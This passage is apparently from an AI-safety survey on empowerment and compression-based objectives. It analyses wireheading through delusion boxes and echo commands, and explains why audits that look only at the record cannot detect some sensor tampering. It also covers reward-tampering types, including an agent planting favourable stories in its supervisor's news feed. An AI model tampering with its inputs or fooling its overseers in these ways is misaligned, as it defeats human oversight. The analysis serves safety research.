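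A short horizon causes similar trouble. Someone who moves at random on an open grid still affects which cell they occupy one step later, whatever their goal. The bound holds only once γ is close enough to 1, and the theorem doesn't specify how close. Myers and colleagues used a standard value of 0.9 in their simulations, which gives a horizon of about ten steps.

The remaining assumption is that the person is noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect after taking it. Such a person makes random mistakes but no systematic ones. Someone at the four-button panel who doesn't know that the wires have all shifted by one place makes a systematic mistake. They always press the button that used to produce the outcome they want, so they never get it. If they are equally likely to want any of the four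 outcomes, their presses still carry 2 bits of information about the outcome.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the bound applies to an average over possible goals, not to any one person's goal. Suppose only room A is open, and an assistant can open rooms B, C and D by closing A. If a person is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, their chance of reaching the right one rises from 1/4 to 3/4. But someone who wants A goes from certain success to certain failure. If only one goal is possible, the theorem guarantees nothing, because actions can't reveal a goal that is already certain, so E falls to zero at long horizons.

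A lower bound can also rise while the quantity it bounds falls. If β equals e, an assistant could raise √E from 0.1 to 0.4 while the average reward drops from 0.9 to 0.5, without violating the theorem. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits the person's other options. For example, having a child leaves a family with far fewer holidays to choose from, but an assistant shouldn't make it harder for families to have children.

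### Cannell's convergence argument

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and can simply empower people, whatever they turn out to want. He reasons that money, health, knowledge and influence help with almost any distant goal, so people with very different goals should make similar plans for the near future. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In a reply to a comment, he adds that as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, then for a wide class of values, the plan that maximises a person's power approaches the plan that maximises what they value.

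He also appeals to evolution. He estimates that humans reproduce about 10¹¹ neural clock cycles after birth, or 32 years at 100 cycles per second. He argues that no brain could plan each action by its effect on reproduction that far ahead, so evolution gave people drives for things that are useful along the way. He thinks this can explain curiosity, the desire for status and even most fun. Byrnes accepts that evolution may have favoured these drives because they lead to empowerment, but he objects that people want fun for its own sake. An AI that pursued only their empowerment would therefore pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

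Designers usually worry that a proxy will stop tracking its target once a system optimises it hard (Goodhart's law). Cannell argues that empowerment is the one proxy that should keep tracking its target, because by construction the best plans for almost all reasonable goals converge on it. He describes it as close to the median of all self-centred utility functions. He also argues that people's values change over time and that errors in predicting them compound, so an AI that handled this uncertainty correctly would predict a very wide range of possible future values. In his view, maximising empowerment amounts to planning for that whole range.

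This is a good argument for the early part of a plan. Planners who want room B and planners who want room C should both turn right. At the junction they head for different rooms, and a planner that valued only open options would wait there if it could. Turner and colleagues' theorem supports the shared right turn, but Cannell's limit requires the whole plans to agree. Closeness to the median goal also gives limited protection to a person whose goal is different.

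In the comments on Cannell's article, Charlie Steiner objects that convergence erases the differences between goals. He compares the way people's values change as they reflect on them to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond and others flow to the ocean. He worries that too many rivers lead to the ocean: "Being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." A human, a sadist and a paperclip maximizer can all use power, so an AI whose only goal is their power has no reason to preserve what distinguishes them. It even has a reason to discourage them from acting on their goals, since acting can use up power.

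Cannell replies that people's futures diverge, and that each person has their own path even if all the good paths involve gaining power. He also argues that an AI that truly sought to empower someone would give them power over the AI itself, which they could use for whatever they valued. This reply works if people receive the power and remain free to give it up for things they value. But letting them do so never improves the score of an AI that maximises empowerment, so some other part of the design would have to protect that freedom. Cannell expects the need to preserve a person's identity to limit how far the AI could alter what they want. Steiner answers that this would only constrain the AI's search, and that the AI would still favour the most powerful version of the person within that constraint.

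Steiner also addresses the claim about over-optimisation. He compares Cannell's argument with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI could serve human values by seeking surprising ways to compress data. Music is compressible, but an AI optimising for compressibility wouldn't produce it. Similarly, friendship and status give people more influence than loneliness and contempt do, but people didn't arrive at them by asking what would maximise their control. So even if good things score higher than their opposites on compressibility or influence, the highest-scoring things may not be good.

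Convergence also makes an AI's motives harder to detect. Cannell accepts that an AI seeking its own power and an AI seeking power for people would make very similar plans at first, so observers may be unable to tell the two AIs apart from what they say or do. An early rise in a score for human options would therefore be weak evidence that the AI was seeking power for people.

### Spending, commitment and the wish to die

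Options are useful because people can eventually choose among them, and choosing usually uses some of them up. Suppose an assistant scores a person by the savings they will have in 30 years. If savings grow by 5 percent a year, a $100 dinner tonight lowers that score by about $432. Because the assistant always looks 30 years ahead, the same comparison recurs every year, and the person never goes out for dinner.

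Cannell agrees that empowerment favours saving over spending. He suggests matching the AI's discount rate, the rate at which it gives less weight to later benefits, to the person's own. He would also use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which is why his title includes the word "almost". He thinks much apparent spending exchanges one kind of power for another. For example, money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, though he counts an expensive meal eaten alone at home as true spending. One commenter doubts that anyone can easily choose where the long term begins. The AI will be short-sighted if the cutoff is too near and will hoard if it is too distant. Cannell's compromise is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of learning what people value in the near term.

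The same commenter considered a research project on human empowerment but dropped it, partly because people sometimes want fewer options. Tourists board a submarine they can't leave until it surfaces, and environmentalists let others tie them to trees. An assistant that tries to keep a person's options open may stop them from completing such choices, as happened with a simulated lunar lander that hovered instead of landing. Cannell replies that the game is too short, and that over a longer horizon with limited fuel, landing safely would also be the empowering choice. This reply works better for the lander than for the protesters, who have a reason to make their commitment hard to undo.

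In economics, Kreps's assumption that a menu is at least as good as any part of it rules out wanting to remove an option, so his model can't describe a dieter who prefers a restaurant without cake. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to allow a preference for commitment in some circumstances, and *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) relaxes both of Kreps's main assumptions. If people can want fewer options, adding one can raise or lower a menu's value, and counting the options doesn't show which.

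The hardest case is a person who wants to die. In the same discussion, the commenter JenniferRM imagines deciding, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, that she doesn't consent to go on living. Cannell concedes that an AI optimising only for her empowerment would favour her staying alive. He suggests that she might be powerful enough by then for its objective not to matter, and that an AI serving humanity as a whole might tolerate some such deaths because they would barely change total empowerment. JenniferRM answers that the proposal has failed if she has to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want.

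Cannell later argues that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, and he counts it in empowerment's favour that an empowering AI would do so. He imagines Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and would probably still accept a cure. The example is persuasive about Bob, whose wish to die comes from the tumour, but it doesn't show what an AI should do when someone still wants to die after treatment and long reflection. Another commenter notes that several countries permit euthanasia. Cannell grants elsewhere in the discussion that his convergence result clearly fails for people who want to die.

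### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Power is valuable mostly as a means, and a system that rewards a means for its own sake can perform very badly. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate the difference between means and ends with chess. A player protects the queen only because doing so helps to win, so a designer can give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. In most other settings, means and ends can't be separated so cleanly.

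Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the consequences in a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to reach a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step. At the stepping stone it can either stay or move on to a goal, where the reward is a large amount M. From the goal it returns to the common state.

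Suppose M is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 50. A full cycle takes 52 steps on average, 50 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. The agent averages 99/52, or about 1.90, per step. Now suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20, which is 5, knowing that it leads to the goal. A full cycle then appears to earn 105/52, or about 2.02, per step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 5 per step.

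| Plan | True reward per step | Reward per step as the designer wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving toward the goal | 1.90 | 2.02 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the written reward stays on the stepping stone forever and gets the worst possible true result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing means and ends even slightly can have this effect. They blend the true reward with the value of each state, which includes the reward the agent can expect later. However small the share of value in the blend, the agent gets stuck once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. With the numbers above, a share of about 3 percent is enough.

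Marklund and colleagues don't discuss empowerment, but an agent that maximised it would also stop at the stepping stone. There, staying and moving on reliably lead to different states, which gives one bit of empowerment over one step. In the common state, trying to leave rarely works, so empowerment is only about 0.01 bits. At the goal, nothing the agent does makes a difference, so empowerment is zero. Over two or more steps, an agent on the stepping stone can choose which of the three states to end up in, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the maximum for a three-state world. As Cannell's argument would predict, every good plan in this world passes through the stepping stone, but an agent that scores only its options stays there instead of going on to the goal.

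Learning rewards from people's choices can produce the same mistake. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which might cook her more vegetables when she would rather have healthier ice cream. The standard method for learning from such choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within the sequences they are shown. If people also consider what each sequence will lead to, the method can learn value instead of reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons of single steps, it learns the value of each state up to a constant. In the three-state world, an agent trained on this learned reward gets stuck on the stepping stone.

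They point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which this seems to have happened. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for moving up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung instead of collecting the key.

A world is risky in this way when its most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some states leading to them are easy to stay in but unpleasant or costly. Much of human life fits this description. For example, people can save for a wedding for years but can't hold one every week. However, Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about slight mixtures only for the three-state world, and they expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too strict for real settings. They also cite earlier work showing that designers can reward progress without changing which plan is best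 if they construct the extra reward in a particular way.

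## The formal case that a wireheaded agent still scores high

The agent that stays on the stepping stone gets a bad result but does control where it goes next. An agent that can write its own observations can score high without controlling anything else. Computer scientists first analysed this problem for agents that pursue rewards, goals or correct predictions. By the same reasoning, tampering can raise an agent's empowerment score to the highest value its sensors allow without leaving a trace in the data.

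### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", an imagined device that sits between an agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program. The world responds to the action with an observation, the program transforms that observation, and the agent receives only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for anything that gives a real agent control over its own input, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

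Ring and Orseau model their agents on AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and plans perfectly. No real computer could run it. They consider four kinds of agent, each maximising something different, and ask which would use the box. They support their answers with arguments, not full proofs.

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which arrives as part of its observation and lies between 0 and 1. With the box, it can set the reward to 1 at every step. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to having such a box, and honest work earns 0.5 per step on average. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), because the agent can't earn more than 1 per step even in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 2/3.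 If honest work earned 0.9, the threshold would be about 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as it needs to be.

A goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the payoff halves with each step of delay. If the box can produce the right observations in 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the agent should use the box whenever P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes errors because the real world is complicated, so it programs the box to output something simple. Both agents lose sight of the world because they have to replace their observations, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite only its reward and still see everything else.

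The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many explanations of its experience as it can. Observations it has written itself rule out very little, so Ring and Orseau argue that it would not use the box consistently.

An agent with a delusion box may still act on the world. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's code, which could leave it unable to use the box. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a paper on cautious agents, notes that stable wireheading could plausibly require taking control of all existing infrastructure.

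### Empowerment inside the box

Ring and Orseau did not analyse empowerment. The derivation that follows is original and does not come from a published source, but it needs only a standard bound from information theory. Mutual information can never exceed the uncertainty about the observation. If a sensor has k possible readings, that uncertainty is at most log₂ k. Hence

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ k.

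An 8-bit sensor has 256 possible readings, so an agent that relies on it has at most 8 bits of observation-based empowerment at each step. Suppose the agent has four actions outside the box, each of which reliably leads to a different reading. Its empowerment there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Inside the box, it can write any of the 256 readings. If it picks them equally often, H(S) is 8 bits, and H(S|A) is zero because each choice fixes the reading. Its empowerment is therefore 8 bits, which is the most it could get from controlling the outside world.

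The agent does need enough different actions to select a reading. With only four buttons, it has at most 2 bits in one step, with or without a box. Over four steps it can press 4⁴ = 256 different sequences, so a box that gives each sequence its own reading again yields 8 bits. Without the box, the agent usually gets fewer bits because many sequences have the same result. For example, four moves north, south, east or west on an open grid can end in only 25 different cells, which gives 4.64 bits.

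Even a faulty box can give the agent more empowerment than it has outside. If the box writes a random wrong reading one time in ten, the capacity falls from 8 bits to about 6.73, which is still more than three times the capacity outside. The agent also doesn't have to be sure that the box works. If it would have 8 bits with a working box and none with a broken one, trying the box gives more empowerment on average than the 2 bits outside once the agent thinks the chance that it works is above one in four. An agent whose honest actions already produce all 256 readings reliably would gain no empowerment from the box, but its score would also stay the same if someone else moved it into one.

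Empowerment also leaves the agent free to write ordinary-looking readings. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, represents tampering as a function that converts the reward the agent should have received into the reward it observes. The obvious choice for a reward-maximising agent is a function that always returns 1. Someone who looked at the record might become suspicious because the rewards never vary. An agent that maximises empowerment needs only the ability to write different readings. It can fill its record with pictures of a normal working day and keep its 8 bits, as long as it can still use the box.

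### Echo commands and mirrors

An agent can connect its output to its input with ordinary tools. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell points out that in a text-only world, an echo command, which prints whatever the agent types after it, would nearly maximise the capacity from actions to observations. Suppose an agent can type any of 256 characters and sees one character in response. The echo command gives it 8 bits per character. A command that saves a file and reports only success or failure gives at most 1 bit, however important the file is.

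Cannell's other example is a mirror. A robot facing a blank wall sees the same wall however it moves its arms, while a robot facing a mirror sees a different image for every pose. He adds that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality. The mirror is a less clear case of wireheading than the delusion box, because the image is accurate and the robot really has moved its arms. But the mirror still raises the robot's score without giving it any more influence over the room, and protecting the camera against tampering would not prevent this.

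### Why no threshold can reveal some tampering

An auditor could spot a tampering agent by its high score if the auditor knew the limit of the agent's real control. In the example with four actions, if that limit were known to be 2 bits, any score above 2 would be a warning. But the score doesn't include this limit, and an auditor who has only the actions and observations may have nothing to compare the score with.

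Suppose an agent sends commands to eight lamps in a warehouse. Each lamp can be on or off, so there are 256 patterns, and a camera reports which pattern it sees. In one warehouse, the lamps and camera work normally. In another, the agent's commands go directly into the camera's output and the lamps stay dark. If the agent sends the command for lamps one and four, the reading in both warehouses shows lamps one and four lit. The readings also match for the other 255 commands and for any sequence of commands.

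The two warehouses therefore produce identical records for any commands the agent might send. Any function of the record, whether it calculates empowerment, novelty, compressibility or anything else, returns the same value for both, so an alarm that sounds when this value crosses a threshold will sound in both warehouses or in neither.

Random noise doesn't change the conclusion. If every action sequence gives the same observation probabilities in both worlds, every function of the record has the same distribution in both. A test that catches 95 percent of tampered worlds would also raise a false alarm in 95 percent of untampered ones. An auditor who starts out thinking tampering is 10 percent likely should still think so after reading the entire record.

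The argument requires the two worlds to match for every possible action. In many real cases, they match only for the actions the agent has taken so far. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* gives an example in which human operators evaluate an agent and type in its reward. One explanation of the agent's experience is that reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. A more benign explanation, that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, can also fit the data. If that one is right, seizing the keyboard would presumably earn little. The agent could find out which is right by seizing the keyboard.

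An ordinary Bayesian agent, which weighs both explanations by their probability, would benefit from this experiment. The paper proposes a pessimistic agent that values a plan by the worst result among the explanations it takes seriously. If the benign explanation is among them, this agent would expect little from wireheading and have little reason to try it. This may prevent the tampering, but the agent then doesn't learn which explanation is correct. Designers shouldn't want it to find out if tampering is the only way to do so.

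### Counting effects on the world instead

The usual reply is to use state-based empowerment. In the working warehouse, the agent's commands determine the lamps and carry 8 bits of information about them, while in the other warehouse they carry none. Cannell recommends this version and expects it to largely avoid the problem with echo commands and mirrors, because an agent senses only a small part of the world's state at any moment.

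*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) develops a similar idea for agents in general. An agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states in that model. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

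Hibbard tests the idea on a small world with three true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them and scores a point whenever it matches the hidden one. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value one step in a hundred. The agent can also overwrite what it observes, which gives it a delusion box. Hibbard shows that once the agent has learned the correct model, it leaves the box off, because it predicts that using the box would make its estimates of the hidden variable less accurate. Under his rules, an agent that keeps observing always matches the hidden variable, but after 70 steps with its observations overwritten, it would be right only about 72 percent of the time.

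This is an improvement because the agent now loses points by blinding itself, but the protection depends on the agent's continued need for information. Hibbard notes that once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable world, its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing. He also demonstrates the approach with examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. Designers still have to describe which part of the learned model matters, such as the health of a particular person, and that description may match nothing in the model or the wrong thing.

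The agent also has to learn that there is a world behind the box. In Hibbard's example, it can turn the box on, turn it off a few steps later and find that the sequence of observations has usually advanced by the number of steps that passed. This is good evidence that the hidden variables kept changing while the agent couldn't see them. An agent that started with the box on and could not turn it off would never see this evidence.

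Calculating state-based empowerment for the warehouses runs into the same problem, because it requires knowing the state of the lamps. If a model infers that state from the camera, it gets the same readings in both warehouses and produces the same estimate.

| Measure | Lamps work | Commands go into the camera's output |
|---|---|---|
| Observation-based empowerment | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Empowerment over the actual lamps | 8 bits | 0 bits |
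| Empowerment over the lamps as inferred from the camera | 8 bits | 8 bits |

A model that included the fault would give the right answer, but the information about the fault would have to come from something other than these commands and readings. State-based empowerment can therefore discourage an agent from using a box it understands, but the reported score still can't reveal a box whose output the agent mistakes for the world.

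In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a good reply when the agent can notice its model's errors. It is weaker for the faulty warehouse, where the model predicts every reading correctly and is wrong only about the lamps.

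Even with a perfect measurement of the state, empowerment would count effects nobody cares about. A one-gigabyte memory stick holds 8 billion bits, so an agent with enough time to fill it could gain far more state-based empowerment by storing random numbers than by learning to operate every door and appliance in a house.

### Agents that seek knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent shows that a signal based on observations need not reward tampering. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent can fake a reward but can't teach itself something by writing it into the environment, because it already knows what it will write. He thinks knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he says he isn't completely sure.

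Suppose an agent knows that it has a box and considers eight explanations of the world outside equally likely. If each real observation rules out half of those remaining, three observations identify the right one, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of knowledge. If the agent instead sets the box to display a particular reading, all eight explanations predict that reading, so the agent gains 0 bits of knowledge, even though the box gives it 8 bits of empowerment. Empowerment is highest when observations can vary widely but the agent's actions determine them completely, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent benefits from observations it can't predict even when it knows its own action.

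Ring and Orseau's argument has the same form. The agent leaves the delusion box alone because observations that come from its own program can't help it distinguish between the many possible worlds that contain such a box, while observations from the outside world can. Strictly, their argument applies to an agent that already knows how the world works and chooses actions that would be informative to one that doesn't. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

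Noise complicates this because the 2011 agent measures knowledge by how improbable its observations are, so it can't distinguish surprise that teaches it something from surprise that doesn't. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The first toss gives the agent 1 bit of surprise and 1 bit of knowledge, and further tosses give neither. A coin known to be fair gives 1 bit of surprise on every toss but no knowledge. Orseau says in the interview that the agent works only in deterministic environments and may otherwise stare at a detuned television forever, which one could well call self-delusion.

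*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes agents that seek entropy, or surprise, from agents that seek information about which world they are in. The two goals coincide in deterministic environments but not in noisy ones. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with a source of random observations next to the starting position. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the source constantly, while an information-seeking agent ignored it.

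Noise could also make the delusion box attractive again. If an agent could program its box to display one of 256 readings at random, it would get 8 bits of surprise at every step. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard therefore adds two conditions to the claim that a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the real world: the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent cannot predict the environment.

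In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an agent that seeks information rather than surprise. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never leave. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Random readings from a box would have no value to this agent, because they wouldn't change its beliefs about which world it is in.

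The improved agent solves the incentive problem for a box it programs itself, but its score still can't reveal every kind of deception. Information gain is calculated from the agent's prior beliefs, actions and observations, so if someone else connected the agent to a detailed simulated world, it could learn as much there as in a real one and score just as high.

### Types of tampering and independent evidence

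Writing observations is only one way to corrupt a score. Everitt and Hutter (2018) classify the ways in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced with a paper on reward tampering. They diagram everything that influences an agent's reward and, for each part of the diagram, ask whether the designer could have specified it wrongly and whether the agent could change it. Their examples of tampering, most of them hypothetical, have counterparts for an agent that maximises empowerment.

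| What the agent changes | Everitt and Hutter's example | Counterpart for empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | A system administration program finds the variable that sets its reward and raises it | Overwriting the calculated number of bits |
| The reward function | An agent designs its own software update, which always gives it maximum reward | Replacing the formula for channel capacity |
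| The observations | A surveillance agent rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras | Writing readings through a delusion box |
| The training data | An AI that runs a city approves its own actions through the residents' feedback form | Corrupting the data from which a model learns to infer states |

Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering from misleading observations that no one has altered, such as those of a cleaning robot that points its camera at the clean part of a room. The mirror is also a case of misleading observations rather than tampering.

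The distinctions matter because one remedy works for only some types. Everitt and Hutter recommend that an agent imagine possible futures and evaluate them with its current reward function, instead of predicting what its reward signal will be. An agent that plans this way gains nothing by changing the signal or the function, because neither change affects the evaluation. It can still gain by corrupting its observations, because the current function would give a high score to a future full of good-looking observations. An agent that planned with its current empowerment formula would likewise have no reason to overwrite its score, but it would still have a reason to enter the box.

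Everitt and Hutter deal with corrupted observations by adding information from people. In their example, an agent controls everything it observes but not the feedback that a person provides. The person sees that the situation is bad and reports this to the system that calculates the reward. That system learns to give less reward for those observations, so the agent has to do something useful or find a new way to fool it. Everitt and Hutter say this greatly reduces the incentive to tamper but isn't a perfect defence. Its success depends largely on how quickly the system learns and how easily the agent can find new ways to fool it.

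The auditor can detect tampering only with information that differs between the honest and the tampered world and arrives by a route the agent can't control. In the warehouse, suppose the auditor initially puts the probability of tampering at 50 percent and sends someone to check whether a lamp that should be on is on. If this person reports correctly nine times in ten, a report that the lamp is dark raises the probability to 90 percent. If a second person, who makes independent mistakes at the same rate, also reports that it is dark, the probability rises to almost 99 percent. But if both people watch the lamp through the warehouse camera, their reports leave the probability at 50 percent, because they would see the same picture whether or not the agent had tampered.

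The reference summaries in Africa and Ting's experiment were independent evidence of this kind, because the model could not change them by grading itself. Such evidence could also come from a second sensor on separate wiring, an inspection of the first sensor, or knowledge of what the agent's motors can physically do.

Each of these sources helps only as long as the agent cannot corrupt it too. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that hacks its supervisor's news feed and inserts stories about how much it has improved the world. The supervisor's feedback could then be sincere but no more informative than the agent's own observations.

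## Thought experiments in which a world is arranged to score high

An agent can also score high without corrupting any sensor, if it arranges the world so that an accurate measurement is high. Critics of a proposed signal often use thought experiments to look for such arrangements. They take the formula literally, ask which possible world would score highest, and check whether anyone would want to live in it.

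### Compression progress

One well-known exchange of this kind concerns compression progress, one of the richness measures. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps improving a program that compresses the record. Whenever an improvement lets the program encode the record in fewer bits, the agent earns a reward proportional to the number of bits saved.

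Suppose the record holds 1,000 positions of falling apples at 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits. The agent then discovers a law of gravity that takes 500 bits to write down and leaves 2 bits of error to record per position. The record now takes 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 bits, so the agent earns 7,500. Watching more apples fall earns it almost nothing, because it already knows the law.

Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains much of science and art. Newton's law let physicists compress their observations of falling objects, and general relativity let them compress the deviations from Newton's predictions. In Schmidhuber's theory, data are beautiful to an observer who can encode them briefly, and interesting while the encoding is getting shorter. A listener therefore tires of a song they have just heard ten times, gets little from completely unfamiliar music, and prefers a song with a new pattern they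 can quickly learn. In the 2008 paper, curiosity supplements other rewards, and Schmidhuber sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls Schmidhuber telling the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, that gains in compression were the only utility function an AI needed. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that science does improve compression, but that a simple device would improve it far more. The device would encrypt a long string of identical digits with a secret key, show the agent the result, and later reveal the key.

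Suppose the string is a million 1s and the key is 256 bits long. Without the key, the output looks random and the agent has to store all million bits. With the key, it can store the key and an instruction to encrypt a million 1s, which might take 500 bits. It saves 999,500 bits, about 133 times as many as it saved with gravity. The device has to choose the key itself, because the agent would gain nothing from learning a key it already knew. The key also has to be much shorter than the message, or storing it would cancel most of the savings.

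How often the device produces reward depends on how the designer calculates it. If the agent is rewarded for any fall in the compressed length of its record, every new key earns another 999,500 bits. But the designer could run the old and new compressors on the same record, with the key included, and reward only the difference in compressed length. Once the agent had learned to look for keys, even its old compressor could decrypt the next string, so the next key would earn nothing. This stricter rule limits Yudkowsky's device, but the agent could get around it by building a device that used a new scrambling rule each time. The agent would then have an endless supply of easy puzzles and little reason to study physics instead.

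*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) returns to the idea to help a self-improving AI system choose what to learn from. The system can measure compression progress only after it has done the learning, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as a forecast of future progress. They start from Kʳ(x), the length of the shortest program that produces the data x within r steps. As r grows, this length can only stay the same or fall, and each fall represents a discovery. They prove that the chance of another discovery shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, and confirm the trend in experiments with three simple kinds of computer.

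An agent that used this forecast would lose interest in a scrambled string after working on it for a long time without success, but a device that revealed its keys quickly would prevent this. A revealed key also fits Herrmann and Schmidhuber's definition of interestingness well. They consider a new object most interesting when it and the system's existing record make each other easier to compress, as a key does for the string it decrypts. The forecast estimates how much a system can still learn, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that the learning may be worthless to people.

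### Depth relative to human history

Another proposal, from an online discussion about controlling a superintelligent AI, tries to tie a richness measure to humanity. It uses logical depth, which Charles Bennett defined in 1988. Roughly, the depth of an object is the running time of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because the shortest program just contains the digits and prints them. A table of perfect chess moves is deep, because a short program could produce it but would take a very long time.

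D(u) is the depth of the universe at some future time, D(h) is the depth of human history so far, and D(u/h) is the depth of the universe when the program is given human history as input. The proposer first suggested that the AI maximise D(u/h) / D(u). The proposer wanted to stop the AI from destroying humanity and left utopia as a separate problem. During the discussion, the proposer twice found mistakes in the formula and suggested alternatives.

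A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose human history took 100 units of computing time. In one future, people build on their past, and computing this future takes 1,000 units from scratch or 900 starting from human history. In another, a machine spends 1,000 units on calculations that don't depend on human history, so starting from that history saves no time. In a third, nobody is alive and only a complete archive of human history remains. The archive takes 100 units to produce from scratch and almost none to copy, so starting from human history saves about 100 units, as much as in the first future.

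| Future | D(u/h) / D(u) | (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u) | D(u) − D(u/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build on their past | 0.90 | 1.00 | 100 |
| A machine ignores human history | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Only an archive remains | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |

The original ratio and its first correction both rank the machine first. The difference in the last column ranks it last, but gives the archive the same score as the future in which people survive. No future can score much higher than the archive on this measure, because knowing human history can save at most about the time it took to compute that history.

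A critic in the discussion raised a different objection, about a factory in which enslaved people serve as parts of a giant computer. The proposer replied that little of the factory's depth would come from humanity, and that the formula would give a higher score to a world in which everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. The critic saw no reason to expect this. The definition supports the critic, because depth counts steps of computation, and a person doing sums under threat can perform as many as a person painting.

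The critic also suggested that an AI could hide the results of deep computations in slight changes to human artefacts, which would look like noise to anyone without the original blueprints. Another participant asked about events that nobody could predict from human history, such as an AI using an astronomical phenomenon to kill everyone. It wasn't clear that D(u/h) would be defined in that case. The proposer agreed that the idea needed a toy model and a proof.

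### A box that enciphers a person's actions

A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that human empowerment, like a richness measure, has a terrible maximum, though it might seem safer because it is computed from a person's actions. An AI could force a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have as much control as possible but would be unlikely to create a universe they liked.

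Suppose the person answers 20 yes-or-no questions, which allows 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of answers. The box gives each set a different future, so the capacity is 20 bits, the maximum for 20 such answers. A helpful AI would ignore obvious slips and double-check alarming answers, so many sets of answers would lead to the same future and the score would be lower. If 1,000 futures remained, the capacity would be about 10 bits, but the person could choose the one they wanted. With the box, if one future in a thousand is tolerable, the person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting one.

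The commenter says this is partly because most one-to-one mappings from actions to futures have nothing to do with what a person values, which is the same invariance under relabelling. People may also prefer to limit their own power because they want others to have some, or because they worry that power would corrupt their values. They probably also don't want to be able to destroy the sun by accident.

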